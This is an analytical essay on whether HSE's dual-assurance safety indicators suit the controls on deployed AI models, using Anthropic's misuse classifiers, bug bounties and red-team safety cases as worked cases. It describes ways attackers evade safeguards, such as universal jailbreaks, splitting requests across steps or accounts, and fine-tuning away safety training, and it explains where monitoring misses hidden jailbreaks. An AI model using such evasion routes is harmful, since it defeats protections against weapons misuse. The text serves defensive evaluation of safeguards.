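# Whether dual-assurance safety indicators fit the controls that protect deployed AI systems

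## How dual assurance works and what it takes for granted

Dual assurance is a method for checking that the controls against major accidents still work. It comes from *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254, 2006), a guide for chemical plants and other sites where one failure could kill many people. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, wrote the guide with the Chemical Industries Association, a trade body. The method gives each important control two kinds of measure. A leading indicator is a routine check that the control's key tasks are going as intended, such as the share of safety-critical equipment that passes inspection. A lagging indicator counts the times the control failed to do its job, such as leaks from worn hoses. Because the two indicators rest on different evidence, each can expose a fault in the other.

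Companies that offer AI models to the public rely on controls too. They filter out requests for help with weapons, limit the riskiest functions to vetted customers, close the accounts of people who abuse the service, test new versions before switching users over, and respond when something goes wrong. These are deployment controls, which limit harm from an AI system already available to users. HSE offers its dual-assurance model to "other enterprises requiring a high level of assurance", and repeats the offer on the publication page it updated in August 2025. An AI developer seems to fit that description. Whether the method would suit one depends on what it assumes about controls and how they fail, and HSE states few of those assumptions.

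### Where the method came from

Within a fortnight in 2000, BP's petrochemical complex at Grangemouth in Scotland had three serious incidents. On 29 May a damaged underground cable cut the power to much of the site. On 7 June a steam main ruptured near a public road. On 10 June the catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, leaked hydrocarbons during start-up, and they caught fire. Nobody was seriously injured. A Scottish court later fined two BP companies a total of £1 million.

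HSE's *Major Incident Investigation Report BP Grangemouth* (2003) traces the fire back to the 1950s, when somebody fitted the wrong kind of tee-piece to a pipe at the base of a distillation column and covered it with lagging. Some time before the mid-1980s, modifications left the pipework with too little support. Changes in the late 1990s then made the unit harder to run, so operators shut it down and restarted it more often, and the repeated stress probably fatigued the metal near the weld until it failed. The investigators concluded that BP's managers "did not detect and intervene early enough on deteriorating performance". One of their three lessons for the industry was that companies should develop performance indicators for major hazards and report against them. HSE's 2006 guide was an attempt to show companies how to do this.

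Companies already had safety statistics, but these mostly counted injuries. Most injuries at a chemical plant come from causes such as falls and vehicles, so they reveal little about whether a vessel is about to burst. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) gives the example of BP's refinery at Texas City, which suffered a catastrophic explosion in March 2005. Before the accident, its recordable injury rate was a third of the industry average, but its spills rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP had the spill figures, but Hopkins observes that they did not matter to the company. *The Use of Process Safety Performance Indicators to Ensure the Effective Management* (Travers, Beckett and Carter, 2008) reports that the panel that later investigated BP's American refineries advised the company to consult HSE's guidance. By then HSE expected every operator of Britain's highest-hazard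 chemical sites to have process safety indicators or be developing them.

### The six steps

HSE's unit of analysis is the risk control system, the part of a site's safety management that deals with one risk or activity, such as maintenance, staff competence or changes to the plant. First, a company appoints a champion and involves its senior managers, who will have to act on the results. Second, it settles the scope by listing what could go wrong and the immediate cause of each accident. Third, it identifies the control that guards against each cause, states what success would look like (HSE's "desired safety outcome") and sets a lagging indicator to show whether the control delivers it. Fourth, it picks out the few tasks on which that outcome depends and gives each a leading indicator. Fifth, it collects the data, ideally through one person who compiles a single sheet for management and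 warns them of problems. Sixth, it carries out periodic reviews.

Staff must agree on what a control is for before they can measure it. Drawing on his work on HSG254 and many years of advising companies, Travers (2016), in *Why a near-miss is never a leading indicator!*, reports that people who run a critical control often struggle to say what it is for. Without a stated purpose, companies measure whatever is easy to count and take comfort from doing so.

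Each leading indicator also needs a tolerance, the value beyond which a result must be reported to management. For safety-critical maintenance, management might allow no overdue work, or it might accept some. HSE insists that the management team set the tolerance, because the person responsible for the work has an interest in a lenient one. The company must act on every breach of tolerance and every event that a lagging indicator records. It investigates why the control failed and applies the lesson across the organisation. HSE adds that there is little point in collecting the information without follow-up.

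Hopkins accepts the aim but finds the vocabulary muddled. He separates three things that a plant can measure: whether staff carry out safety tasks on time, what failures those tasks uncover, and what failures come to light in normal operation. HSE's formal definition of a leading indicator covers only failures that routine checks uncover, but its examples also include whether tasks are done on time. One of its lagging indicators counts alarms that fail "either in use or during testing", so test failures can count as both leading and lagging. Hopkins concludes that the label matters little so long as the measure shows how well a control is working. Travers and colleagues, writing as HSE staff, also advise companies not to spend much time on which label to use.

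This criticism is fair, but it doesn't undermine the pairing. Dual assurance needs two independent sources of evidence about the same control, one from inspecting the work and the other from watching for failures. A plant can have both without settling whether a failed test is a leading or a lagging indicator.

### One control worked through

The guide's long example is a site that stores bulk chemicals in two tank farms of 80 tanks each. Hexane, methanol, sulphuric acid and other liquids arrive by ship, run through pipelines and leave by road tanker. HSE describes five outcomes that one of the site's controls, inspection and maintenance, should deliver, including no unexpected leaks through equipment failure and no fires from static electricity. It then draws up nine candidate indicators for this control and keeps three.

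| Candidate indicator | Kind | HSE's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected leaks from failed hoses, couplings, pumps, valves, flanges, pipes, tanks or instruments | Lagging | Kept: covers the widest range of equipment, where most problems are likely |
| Leaks due to blocked tank vents | Lagging | Dropped: the count of tank failures can include them |
| Fires or explosions from static electricity | Lagging | Dropped: rare, and the cause is hard to establish |
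| Fires or explosions from faulty electrical equipment | Lagging | Dropped: too rare for the count to be of much use |
| Fires in which detection or fire-fighting equipment failed | Lagging | Dropped: rare, and a better fit under emergency arrangements |
| Share of safety-critical equipment that performs to specification when inspected or tested | Leading | Kept: shows how reliable the equipment is |
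| Share of maintenance actions completed on time | Leading | Kept: shows any backlog of known faults |
| Share of inspections completed on schedule | Leading | Dropped: further from the desired outcome than equipment performance |
| Share of fault-trend analyses completed on schedule | Leading | Dropped: finishing the analysis may not mean that anyone is fixing the faults |

HSE has the company choose among candidate indicators by asking how often it can take each measurement, how quickly the thing measured might deteriorate, whether the measurement would show something abnormal before a serious event, and whether it already has the data. For outcomes, the company also asks, "would you know when this had happened?"

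The most instructive rejected indicator is the percentage of inspections completed on schedule, which HSE describes as frequently used. A site could inspect every hose on time, find a third of them cracked, and still score 100 per cent. The share of equipment that passes is closer to what matters for safety, and it makes the first figure mostly redundant because nobody can calculate it without doing the inspections. Hopkins gives another reason to distrust measures of activity. A manager whose pay depends on how many people they have trained can shorten the course in good conscience, whereas understating the number of failed valves requires dishonesty.

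### When the two indicators disagree

The pairing is most useful at the review, where HSE gives a rule for each kind of disagreement between the indicators. If the leading indicators look poor but the lagging indicator looks fine, HSE says the company is probably measuring the wrong thing. Its example is a site that tracks how many staff have completed induction training when safety depends on competence in one particular process. The remedy is to find a leading indicator that measures the control more directly.

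If the leading indicators are on target and closely linked to the control, but failures keep occurring, the control itself is probably ineffective, meaning that staff are following the procedure but it does not prevent the accident.

HSE qualifies both diagnoses with "likely", and the first needs the qualification more than the second. A low count of failures can mean that few failures happened, but it can also reflect luck or failures that nobody noticed. Suppose a control fails *N* times a year on average, and the operator notices a share *d* of those failures, the detection rate. If failures occur independently, the expected count is *N* × *d*, and the chance of a year with no recorded failures is *e* to the power −*Nd*. A control that fails 20 times a year, with half the failures noticed, would almost never have a year with none recorded. If only one failure in twenty is noticed, the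 expected count falls to one, and the chance of such a year rises to 37 per cent.

HSE's rule does damage in that second case, where the control is failing but the failures go undetected. The leading indicators are poor because of the control's problems, while the lagging indicator looks fine because it misses the failures. A manager who follows the rule concludes that the leading indicators are too remote from the control and replaces them, discarding the only accurate signal. It is worse when the leading indicators look good too, because there is then no disagreement to investigate.

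### Four assumptions

The review rule therefore works only if the lagging count is a fair sample of what is happening. HSE does not say this in those terms, and it does not set out three other conditions that the method seems to need. All four are inferences, each supported by passages in the guide.

One assumption concerns the pace of change. HSE writes that "all systems will deteriorate over time" if nobody checks them, and that a company should review the scope of its indicators "every few years". This implies, though HSE doesn't say so, that a control and the demands on it stay much the same between reviews, so that this month's pass rate means the same as last month's. That is reasonable for a tank farm, because acid doesn't adapt to the gaskets that contain it.

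HSE allows for faster change. It lists new high-risk processes, alterations to the plant and the loss of skilled staff as reasons to revise the indicators, and it warns that audits can be too infrequent to catch rapid deterioration. Travers and colleagues go further and want the metrics updated after any modification to the plant, the process or the controls. But in nearly all of these cases, the company makes the change or sees it happen, and knows when it happened. None involves a control that stops working because an outsider has found a way past it.

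Dual assurance also assumes that a company can list the causes of failure in advance, and that most of them are physical. HSE names wear, corrosion, damage, over- or under-pressure, and fire or explosion as the usual causes of failure in a pipe or tank, and adds overfilling and accidental release for the storage site. It then sets these seven causes against the site's controls in a grid to show managers which control guards against which cause. Travers, citing research by HSE and its laboratory, gives a similar list: corrosion, temperature, pressure, level, mechanical failure, impact and human error.

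HSE's lists of causes include human mistakes as well as physical failures, such as when someone leaves a valve open or a driver pulls away with the hose still attached. They don't include a person who wants the tank to leak and will keep trying different valves until one gives. Matching controls to causes depends on the list being nearly complete and staying that way. For chemical storage, the list is nearly complete because it draws on a century of accidents.

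The third assumption is that failures get noticed. Under the guide, a candidate indicator is a poor choice if the answer to "would you know when this had happened?" is no. Travers likewise has companies ask whether they can detect the adverse outcome. HSE therefore assumes only that each critical control has at least one worthwhile failure count that will pass this test. A hexane spill would pass, because the liquid pools in the bund, the walled enclosure around a tank, where a worker can see and smell it.

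Even in a plant, a lagging indicator can miss a failed control. HSE found that the circuit breaker that should have contained the cable fault at Grangemouth did not operate because small plastic connectors had isolated its relay. Nothing in daily operation would have made this obvious until someone needed the breaker. Functional tests exist to find such dormant faults, and they work because a breaker that trips under test will probably trip in service. The leading indicator can make up for a lagging one that misses the fault, provided the test resembles the real demand.

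Last, the method depends on a supply of near misses, events in which a control failed but serious harm did not follow. HSE says that a lagging event need not cause injury or damage and "can be a near miss, precursor event or undesired outcome". The definition must be this wide because catastrophes at any one site are too rare to count. According to Hopkins, a count is informative when enough events occur in the period to give a meaningful rate. When too few occur, he says, a company should instead count the nearest upstream precursor that happens often enough.

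Travers shows how early a chemical plant can detect a failing control. A level control is meant to keep the liquid within its normal range, so any overshoot is a failure of the control, even one too small to set off the high-level alarm. A gauge records it automatically, long before a spill. HSE does not state explicitly who sees these events. At a storage site, they happen on the company's premises and involve equipment its staff watch and instruments it owns. The people who see them are employees or contractors, so noticing a failure is nearly the same as reporting it. Where the only witness is a customer, or someone with a reason to keep quiet, a failure may be noticed but never counted.

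### What HSE can say in reply

HSE has a good answer to part of this problem. It drops outcomes that would make bad indicators. For inspection and maintenance, it rejects four lagging candidates, three of them at least partly because the events are rare. It sets no separate indicators for earth bonding, the wiring that carries away static electricity, and includes the checks in the maintenance programme instead. For emergencies, it counts the parts of the procedure that fail to perform as designed, because major incidents are too rare at one site to show whether the response limited the harm. Since the method adapts this readily to missing data, the small number of AI disasters is not enough reason to rule it out for AI.

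Hidden events, however, are a harder problem than rare ones. A company with few events knows that it has little data, but one that misses frequent events records zeros that look like success. HSE's filter is meant to catch this too, but it relies on the person choosing the indicator to answer honestly that they would not know, and it offers little guidance for a control where every candidate indicator fails the test. The claim to suit "other enterprises" is therefore best read as conditional. The method should carry over wherever an organisation can say what its control is for, can see a reasonable share of the failures, and can expect the control to last longer than the interval between reviews.

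### The controls on a deployed AI model

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that build the most capable AI models, describes its members' safeguards in a report on what it calls frontier mitigations. Some safeguards change the model itself, by removing dangerous material from the training data or training the model to refuse. Others operate around the model once people are using it. The Forum notes that safeguards can lose their effect as attackers find ways around them, and suggests that developers track detection performance, trends in how sophisticated attacks are, and how often interventions succeed. These measures are effectively indicators, though the Forum sets no tolerances for them and does not match each one to a control.

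Misuse classifiers are separate models that read requests and answers and block those in a prohibited category, such as help with making a biological weapon. Some developers prompt a general language model to judge each exchange. Others train a smaller model, which costs less to run and can stop an answer while the main model is still writing it. Others fit a probe, a very light classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. Any classifier strict enough to catch nearly everything also blocks harmless questions from doctors and students. Users may also try to get past classifiers with jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users can also get past prompted classifiers by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts.

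Access tiers are levels of access to a model, each with its own safeguards and rules about who may use it. A developer might check medical researchers' identity and intended use, then let them discuss pathogens with a version of the model that refuses less. The Frontier Model Forum suggests watching for unusual patterns of use and requiring such users to follow good security practice, so that an intruder cannot reach the less guarded model through them. It also describes staged release, in which access widens from a few closely monitored partners to the general public. The closest equivalent at a chemical site is the permit to work, which a crew must hold before starting a dangerous job. HSE judges permits partly by whether the work follows their conditions.

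In usage enforcement, software searches accounts for signs of abuse, human reviewers look at doubtful cases, and the operator warns, restricts or bans offenders. The Frontier Model Forum describes a graded set of responses, from blocking an answer to ending a session to informing the police in severe cases. Stored logs let staff find patterns that the real-time filters missed, but keeping them takes away some of users' privacy, and human review is slow and hard to scale. None of the ten controls on HSE's storage site is much like this, because they govern equipment, and employees and contractors who, unlike abusive users, are not trying to defeat them.

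Update management covers changes to a system already in service, such as a new version of the model, a retrained classifier or a different threshold for blocking. The corresponding control in HSE's guide is plant change, and one of its measures is whether someone authorised each change beforehand. The Frontier Model Forum gives update management no section of its own, but two of its remarks show why it matters. Probes generally need retraining for each new version of the model they monitor, so updating the model can disable them. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on new examples, can undo a model's safety training with as few as several dozen harmful examples, so the Forum suggests comparing a model's safety before and after.

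Incident response begins when a control has failed. The operator has to establish what happened, stop it (by tightening a filter or withdrawing a version of the model, for example), and tell those who need to know. HSE's counterpart is emergency arrangements, where a site can test its shutdown systems and watch its staff rehearse. The Frontier Model Forum says little about how to run a response. It says more about how to learn of problems and report them: early-warning systems, clear channels through which security researchers can reach developers, and internal thresholds for alerting government agencies. The channels for researchers reflect a difference from the tank farm. The first person to find out that an AI safeguard has failed may be a researcher at another company or the user who broke it, whereas an employee is usually the first to notice a leak at a tank farm.

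## Misuse classifiers that attackers keep testing

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a language model, with misuse classifiers. The classifiers are also language models, and they cut off exchanges that would help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of uses it had defined as prohibited, borderline or harmless. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents the classifiers as a precaution, because the company had not established that the model was capable enough to need them. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists this kind of blocking software among the safeguards developers still use against biological misuse.

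Anthropic's safety policy requires measures that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's dangerous capabilities. The company's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as requiring Anthropic to identify the most likely routes to a weapon and put significant obstacles in them. The company set no numerical target, on the grounds that nobody has solid statistics on how likely AI is to help people make such weapons.

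### The indicators HSE would ask for

Under HSE's method, staff first agree what the control is for. They can take most of the answer from Anthropic's threat model, its account of who might misuse Claude and how. Anthropic is concerned about people with a basic scientific education. It expects them to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and therefore to need a universal jailbreak that leaves the answers detailed and correct. The desired outcome is that nobody gets sustained, accurate help with a biological weapon from the model.

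The lagging indicator would be the number of universal jailbreaks that worked against the classifiers in service, along with how many days each went unfixed. A jailbreak counts even if nobody used it to do harm. In HSE's storage-site example, each control has one lagging indicator and at most two leading ones. One leading indicator could be the share of harmful test requests that the classifiers block, measured weekly on a set that staff keep renewing. The other could be the share of reported jailbreaks that staff fix by a deadline. Management would set tolerances for the leading indicators, perhaps 98 per cent of test requests blocked and no overdue fixes. The lagging indicator needs no tolerance, because HSE wants the company to investigate every failure.

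| | What HSE's method would call for | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Nobody gets sustained, accurate help with a biological weapon | Significant obstacles on the likeliest routes to a weapon |
| Lagging indicator | Number of effective universal jailbreaks, and the days each stayed open | A plan to watch for publicly available ones, and an expected share of days on which one exists |
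| Leading indicator for blocking | Share of harmful requests blocked, on a renewed test set | Block rates from before release, and a plan to check that safeguards perform consistently across products |
| Leading indicator for repair | Share of reported jailbreaks fixed by the deadline | An estimate that fixes often take 1 to 10 days |
| Tolerance | A figure for each leading indicator | Investigation and corrective action within 30 days of a "meaningful change" |

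Anthropic's list of things to watch also includes changes in the threat model, leaked credentials, gaps in what the classifiers cover, and whether the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting jailbreaks, pays enough to attract them. Almost none of these items has a threshold that would require someone to act. Under its policy, the company is supposed to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system is within the accepted range of risk, and the closest it has come to publishing this is the expected share of days. The public report is redacted, so Anthropic may have internal thresholds. Anthropic avoids numerical targets because nobody can measure the chance of a biological attack with much confidence. That reason doesn't apply to these indicators, since anyone with a test set can measure a block rate.

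### What Anthropic measured

The best-known figures come from a public challenge against earlier classifiers, which Anthropic had trained to block questions about chemical weapons. Participants tried to extract answers to eight questions, and a grader compared each answer with a list of details that an unguarded model tends to supply. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Those four each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, with a mean of 50.

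This is good evidence that a universal jailbreak was hard to find, but it does not apply directly to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic points out that the classifiers in service are smaller than the ones in the challenge and are meant to block fewer harmless requests, so they may be easier to beat. The classifiers on Claude Opus 4 also covered only biological weapons at first, which was not the subject of the challenge. The challenge made its classifiers look stronger by counting people who lost interest after one question the same as people the classifiers stopped, but it also helped participants by having the grader tell them how well they were doing, which a real attacker would have to work out alone.

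The jailbreaks also seemed to make the answers worse. Successful jailbreaks scored lower on average than an unguarded model on seven of the eight questions, with the widest gap at 6.0 against 9.6, and slightly higher on the eighth. Much of the shortfall probably comes from the rules, as Anthropic acknowledges, because participants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark.

Anthropic tested the new classifiers automatically before release. They blocked every prompt or answer from an internal trial on planning a biological attack, and 99.7 per cent of 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful questions. They scored only 64.6 and 72.3 per cent on two public question sets, but those sets leave out the most dangerous material, so Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to block everything in them. The most relevant test used attacks that bounty hunters had devised against an early version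 of the classifiers. The new system let through 1.7 per cent of these attacks, compared with 6.9 per cent for an earlier system. That earlier system had withstood thousands of hours of attack without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, so Anthropic had some reason to expect the new one to hold up.

The company also tested how well it could repair the classifiers. It took about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks, divided them by date, and used a language model to generate variations on the older half as training data. The retrained classifier let through 0.53 per cent of the newer half, down from 11 per cent. Building it took less than an hour and evaluating it an hour or two, although deployment could add days. Retraining also made the classifier block more harmless questions, raising the rate from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent on one set of advanced biology questions.

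### The days nobody counts

Anthropic combines these results into a forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks will be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". This rate could serve as a lagging indicator because later events can contradict it. Its usefulness depends on when the counting of days begins.

If someone finds a new universal jailbreak every 40 days and staff take 4 days to fix each one, attackers can bypass the control one day in ten, which is at the favourable end of the forecast. If people also use each jailbreak for 16 days before anyone at the company learns of it, attackers can bypass the control for 20 days in every 40, or one day in two. The company would still record one day in ten, because staff can log only the time between learning of a jailbreak and fixing it.

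If a jailbreak appears every *T* days, goes unnoticed for *u* days and takes *f* days to fix, the control is open for a share (*u* + *f*)/*T* of the time, while the indicator shows *f*/*T*. This assumes that the gaps do not overlap. If jailbreaks arrive at random, some gaps will overlap, and at least one will be open for a share 1 − *e*^(−(*u* + *f*)/*T*) of the time. With the same figures, that share is 39 per cent, while the indicator would show just under 10 per cent.

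An indicator that omits *u* would also lead a manager who relied on it to favour faster repairs, even when noticing jailbreaks sooner would reduce exposure more. If jailbreaks are evenly spaced, cutting the repair time from 4 days to 2 halves the recorded figure but only lowers the true exposure from 50 to 45 per cent. Halving the unnoticed period would lower the true exposure to 30 per cent but leave the recorded figure unchanged.

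The length of each gap matters too. Under Anthropic's threat model, a beginner needs at least weeks of guidance. A four-day gap would close before they had finished, while a 20-day gap might be long enough to be useful, even if the total number of open days over a year were the same.

Anthropic's forecast avoids part of this problem by covering only jailbreaks that anyone could readily find with an internet search. The company pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for these, so they should not go unnoticed for long. But a jailbreak may stay private for some time before it becomes public, and the forecast leaves that time out. Anthropic treats private jailbreaks as separate and less likely threats. It argues that an attacker would have to find one well before all the bounty hunters and hobbyists did, or risk detection by buying one from a seller whose other customers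 never reveal it. This argument is persuasive for a lone beginner but weaker for an organised group that can pay a skilled person and has strong reasons to keep quiet.

### How a searching adversary affects the indicators

An attacker, unlike the load on a hose, looks for requests that the test left out. The block rate of 98.3 per cent is an average over a sample of attacks, but an attacker needs only one method that works. If each attempt had an independent 1.7 per cent chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have an 82 per cent chance of at least one success. One success is far short of the dozens of good answers that the threat model requires, and repeated attempts may get the account banned, but the block rate is still a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve.

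The test set also goes out of date, because it contains attacks that people devised against an early version of the classifiers. The classifiers' score on it can stay high while new methods spread. If staff train the next classifier on the same attacks, the score may rise without any improvement against new ones. Anthropic's experiment with older and newer prompts partly addresses this, because it tested the retrained classifier on later attacks. But the people who wrote those attacks had never faced the retrained classifier, so they had no reason to work around it. Anthropic acknowledges that retraining helps less against jailbreaks unlike those in the training data.

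Tests since the release show how quickly these measurements can go out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests models and their safeguards. Over several generations of models, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly's account of the institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The testers still found one for every system they examined, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. They attributed the large differences between systems mostly to how much effort each company had put into its defences. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies said his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow class of biological requests. That figure isn't directly comparable with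 Anthropic's 50 hours, because the testers and the task were different.

In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This matters for the indicators because Anthropic measured robustness in hours of skilled human effort, and a classifier that takes a person 50 hours to beat may take much less human time to beat with automation. The money an attacker must spend may be a better measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models tested under identical conditions. The safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. Those on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and on Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, held. This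 is encouraging for Anthropic, but it shows only that one group of testers did not break these safeguards in July 2026.

### Bug bounties as indicators

Anthropic's bug bounty pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on its quality and how many questions it works on. Anthropic calculates that someone who earns the top payment in 50 hours makes $520 an hour. The company expects the programme to provide "a regular signal" of how well the classifiers work, so the number of reports seems an obvious lagging indicator.

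The number of reports depends on how much people search. It equals the hours they spend searching, multiplied by the jailbreaks they find per hour, multiplied by the share they report. Suppose that searchers spend 500 hours and report 10 jailbreaks in one quarter, and that higher payments attract 2,000 hours of work and 20 reports in the next. Reports have doubled, but searchers now need 100 hours for each jailbreak instead of 50, so the control is twice as hard to beat. A manager applying HSE's review rule would see leading indicators on target and failures rising, and would conclude that the control was ineffective. A fall in reports is also ambiguous, because the classifiers may have improved, or the best searchers may have lost interest or found a buyer who pays more.

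Dividing reports by the hours spent searching removes much of the ambiguity. Anthropic plans to track how many people are actively searching and to compare its payments with black-market prices for jailbreaks, which would help with the first and third terms. Hours are harder to collect, since outsiders have to estimate their own. A simple count also gives a jailbreak that yields one vague answer the same weight as one that unlocks the whole subject. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the Frontier Model Forum has released a first framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks, though it covers only cybersecurity safeguards. A similar framework for biology would let a company report serious failures separately.

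The two indicators should rest on different evidence, but the 98.3 per cent block rate comes from attacks that bounty hunters submitted. If the company also uses bounty reports to count failures, both indicators depend on the same people and will miss any attack method that none of them tries.

Offline monitoring is a more independent source of evidence. Anthropic runs slower, more powerful classifiers over stored conversations to look for jailbreaks that the real-time ones missed, and these cover ordinary users as well as bounty hunters. Anthropic also intends to run them on bounty traffic, where the attacks are known, which would give a rough detection rate. But Anthropic limits how long it keeps conversations for privacy reasons, and if staff train the monitors on the same list of prohibited uses as the real-time classifiers, both may overlook the same requests.

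### Whether observation can show that a control is secure

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, gives a reason to doubt that any count of failures could show that a system is secure. He argues that one successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, because security concerns what will happen at some unspecified time in the future. A system that has gone years without a breach may be safe, or it may have a flaw that nobody has found yet.

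Herley derives from this the stronger result that nobody can refute a claim that a measure is necessary for security. Refuting it would take an example of a secure system that lacks the measure, and nobody can ever observe that a system is secure. The weaker claim that a measure improves security is almost as hard to refute. If people who use the measure fare no better than those who do not, its defenders can say that it is a backup that matters only when the main defence fails, that attackers found an easier route, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the figures. As a result, Herley argues, evidence can persuade organisations to add defences but never to remove one, so they accumulate defences.

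One successful attack, however, refutes a claim that a measure is sufficient. Claims about improvement can also become testable if they include the conditions under which the measure should make an observable difference. Herley's complaint therefore does not apply to all security claims.

Much of this also applies to storage tanks, since nobody can observe that a tank will never leak. HSE can accept this because it asks for continuing assurance rather than proof, and because last year's leaks are a reasonable guide to this year's. Past failures are a weaker guide when there is an adversary. The argument therefore applies directly to HSE's advice to replace leading indicators that look poor while the lagging indicator looks fine. Under that advice, an absence of recorded failures counts as evidence that the control works, which is the inference Herley rejects.

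Anthropic claims that its classifiers put significant obstacles in an attacker's way. The absence of AI-assisted biological attacks would not confirm this, since there may have been none to prevent, but the company did run one experiment in the form that Herley recommends. It gave 24 people with a scientific education but no training in biology up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. A third had only the internet, a third had an unguarded model, and a third had a guarded model with an expert-built jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two, which did about equally well.

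This result is useful because it could have gone the other way. The jailbreak group even had an extra day because of technical problems, so its poor showing is harder to explain away. But eight people per group is too few to rule out a modest benefit from the jailbreak, and the graders marked written plans rather than laboratory work. Anthropic also cautions that other jailbreaks may degrade the model less. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security researchers should treat their claims as scientists treat theories and revise them as counterexamples appear. For a deployed classifier, that means paying people to keep looking for counterexamples and having a rule for what to do when they find one.

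### Turning continued attack into a forecast

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out such a rule. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper's example is an imaginary developer whose assistant could help beginners cause large-scale harm. Experts draw up a set of harmful requests that represents the work involved in causing that harm. A red team, which the developer pays to attack its own safeguards, then tries to get the assistant to answer them. The developer records how many requests each member gets answered in a given time, and uses the results to draw a curve showing how long it takes to evade the safeguards.

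The developer then converts that time into risk. Suppose a beginner has a 10 per cent chance of success after 30 days with an unguarded assistant, and evading the safeguards would take another 20 days. With the guarded assistant, the same person reaches 10 per cent only after 50 days. If few beginners would persist that long, the safeguards have removed most of the added risk. The added risk is *U* = *aD* ∫ [*g*(*t*) − *n*(*t*)] *f*(*t*) d*t*, where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *g*(*t*) is people's chance of success with the guarded assistant, *n*(*t*) is their chance with no assistant, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time they are willing to invest.

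The red team keeps working after release, and may search the internet and buy jailbreaks on the dark web as an attacker might. The developer updates the estimate as results arrive. If the risk forecast for the coming month would exceed a set threshold, the developer must repair the safeguards or restrict access before then. In HSE's terms, the forecast is like a leading indicator with a tolerance. It also answers Herley by his own standard, because the next month's work can refute a claim that a stated red team needs at least a given number of hours.

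Clymer and colleagues say the one-month grace period is arbitrary, and defend it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. Because attempts take time, the risk crosses the threshold only three months later, which leaves room for a month of repairs. But the month begins when the developer identifies the problem, so with these figures the developer has about two months to notice the jailbreak. The 16 unnoticed days in the earlier sum fit well within that time, whereas a private jailbreak that stayed hidden for three months would not. The three-month estimate depends on the example's invented settings and on the assumption that the jailbreak does not change how often people make attempts. A well-publicised jailbreak could easily prompt additional attempts.

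Another assumption is that red-team members are, on average, more skilled than individual beginners. Hiring well makes this easy to arrange, but a beginner doesn't need skill if someone else shares a working method. Clymer and colleagues therefore let the red team look for other people's jailbreaks as well as invent its own. This covers methods that are public or for sale, but not those that a small group keeps to itself, so the forecast can miss private methods just as the bounty can, though it probably misses fewer.

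The safety case also assumes that harm takes a long time. It counts only attempts that last more than two weeks, and Clymer and colleagues admit the argument is hard to make where a few answers would be enough. Anthropic has the same gap. It has provisionally excluded brief exchanges from its main analysis and says its protection against them is weaker. Even a fix within a day would come too late if an attacker could get a workable plan in one afternoon.

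The estimates of *a* and *D* come from expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. This uncertainty affects the absolute risk figure more than the trend. Since *a* and *D* multiply everything else, they cancel out in the ratio of this month's risk to last month's, provided that neither has changed. The forecast may therefore be most useful as a warning that safeguards are weakening, though the remaining terms still rest partly on guesses about how patient attackers are.

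Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing cautious values wherever the experts are unsure, but warn that too much caution leads to "crying wolf". A developer whose forecast crosses the threshold every other month must either keep restricting a product that customers pay for or raise the threshold. HSE has the management team set tolerances so that the team can decide when to intervene, but an AI developer's managers have a commercial interest in a lenient threshold.

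## Restricted access for vetted users

Because strict classifiers also block legitimate work, such as a security engineer's study of attacks, developers now offer one model under different rules for different users. In September 2026 Anthropic released a single model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anyone can use Fable to look for weaknesses in software, but Anthropic passes requests for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a weakness) or for help with a trial break-in to a model from its Opus range. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic reserves it for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences (*Made with Fable 5.1*).

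OpenAI has a trusted-access programme too, and in the same month it limited the most advanced cyber functions of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as a new centre of power because they now help decide which defenders get the best tools. This makes a wrong refusal harmful and gives security firms a commercial reason to describe their work in whatever terms will win approval.

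### Who qualifies, and on what terms

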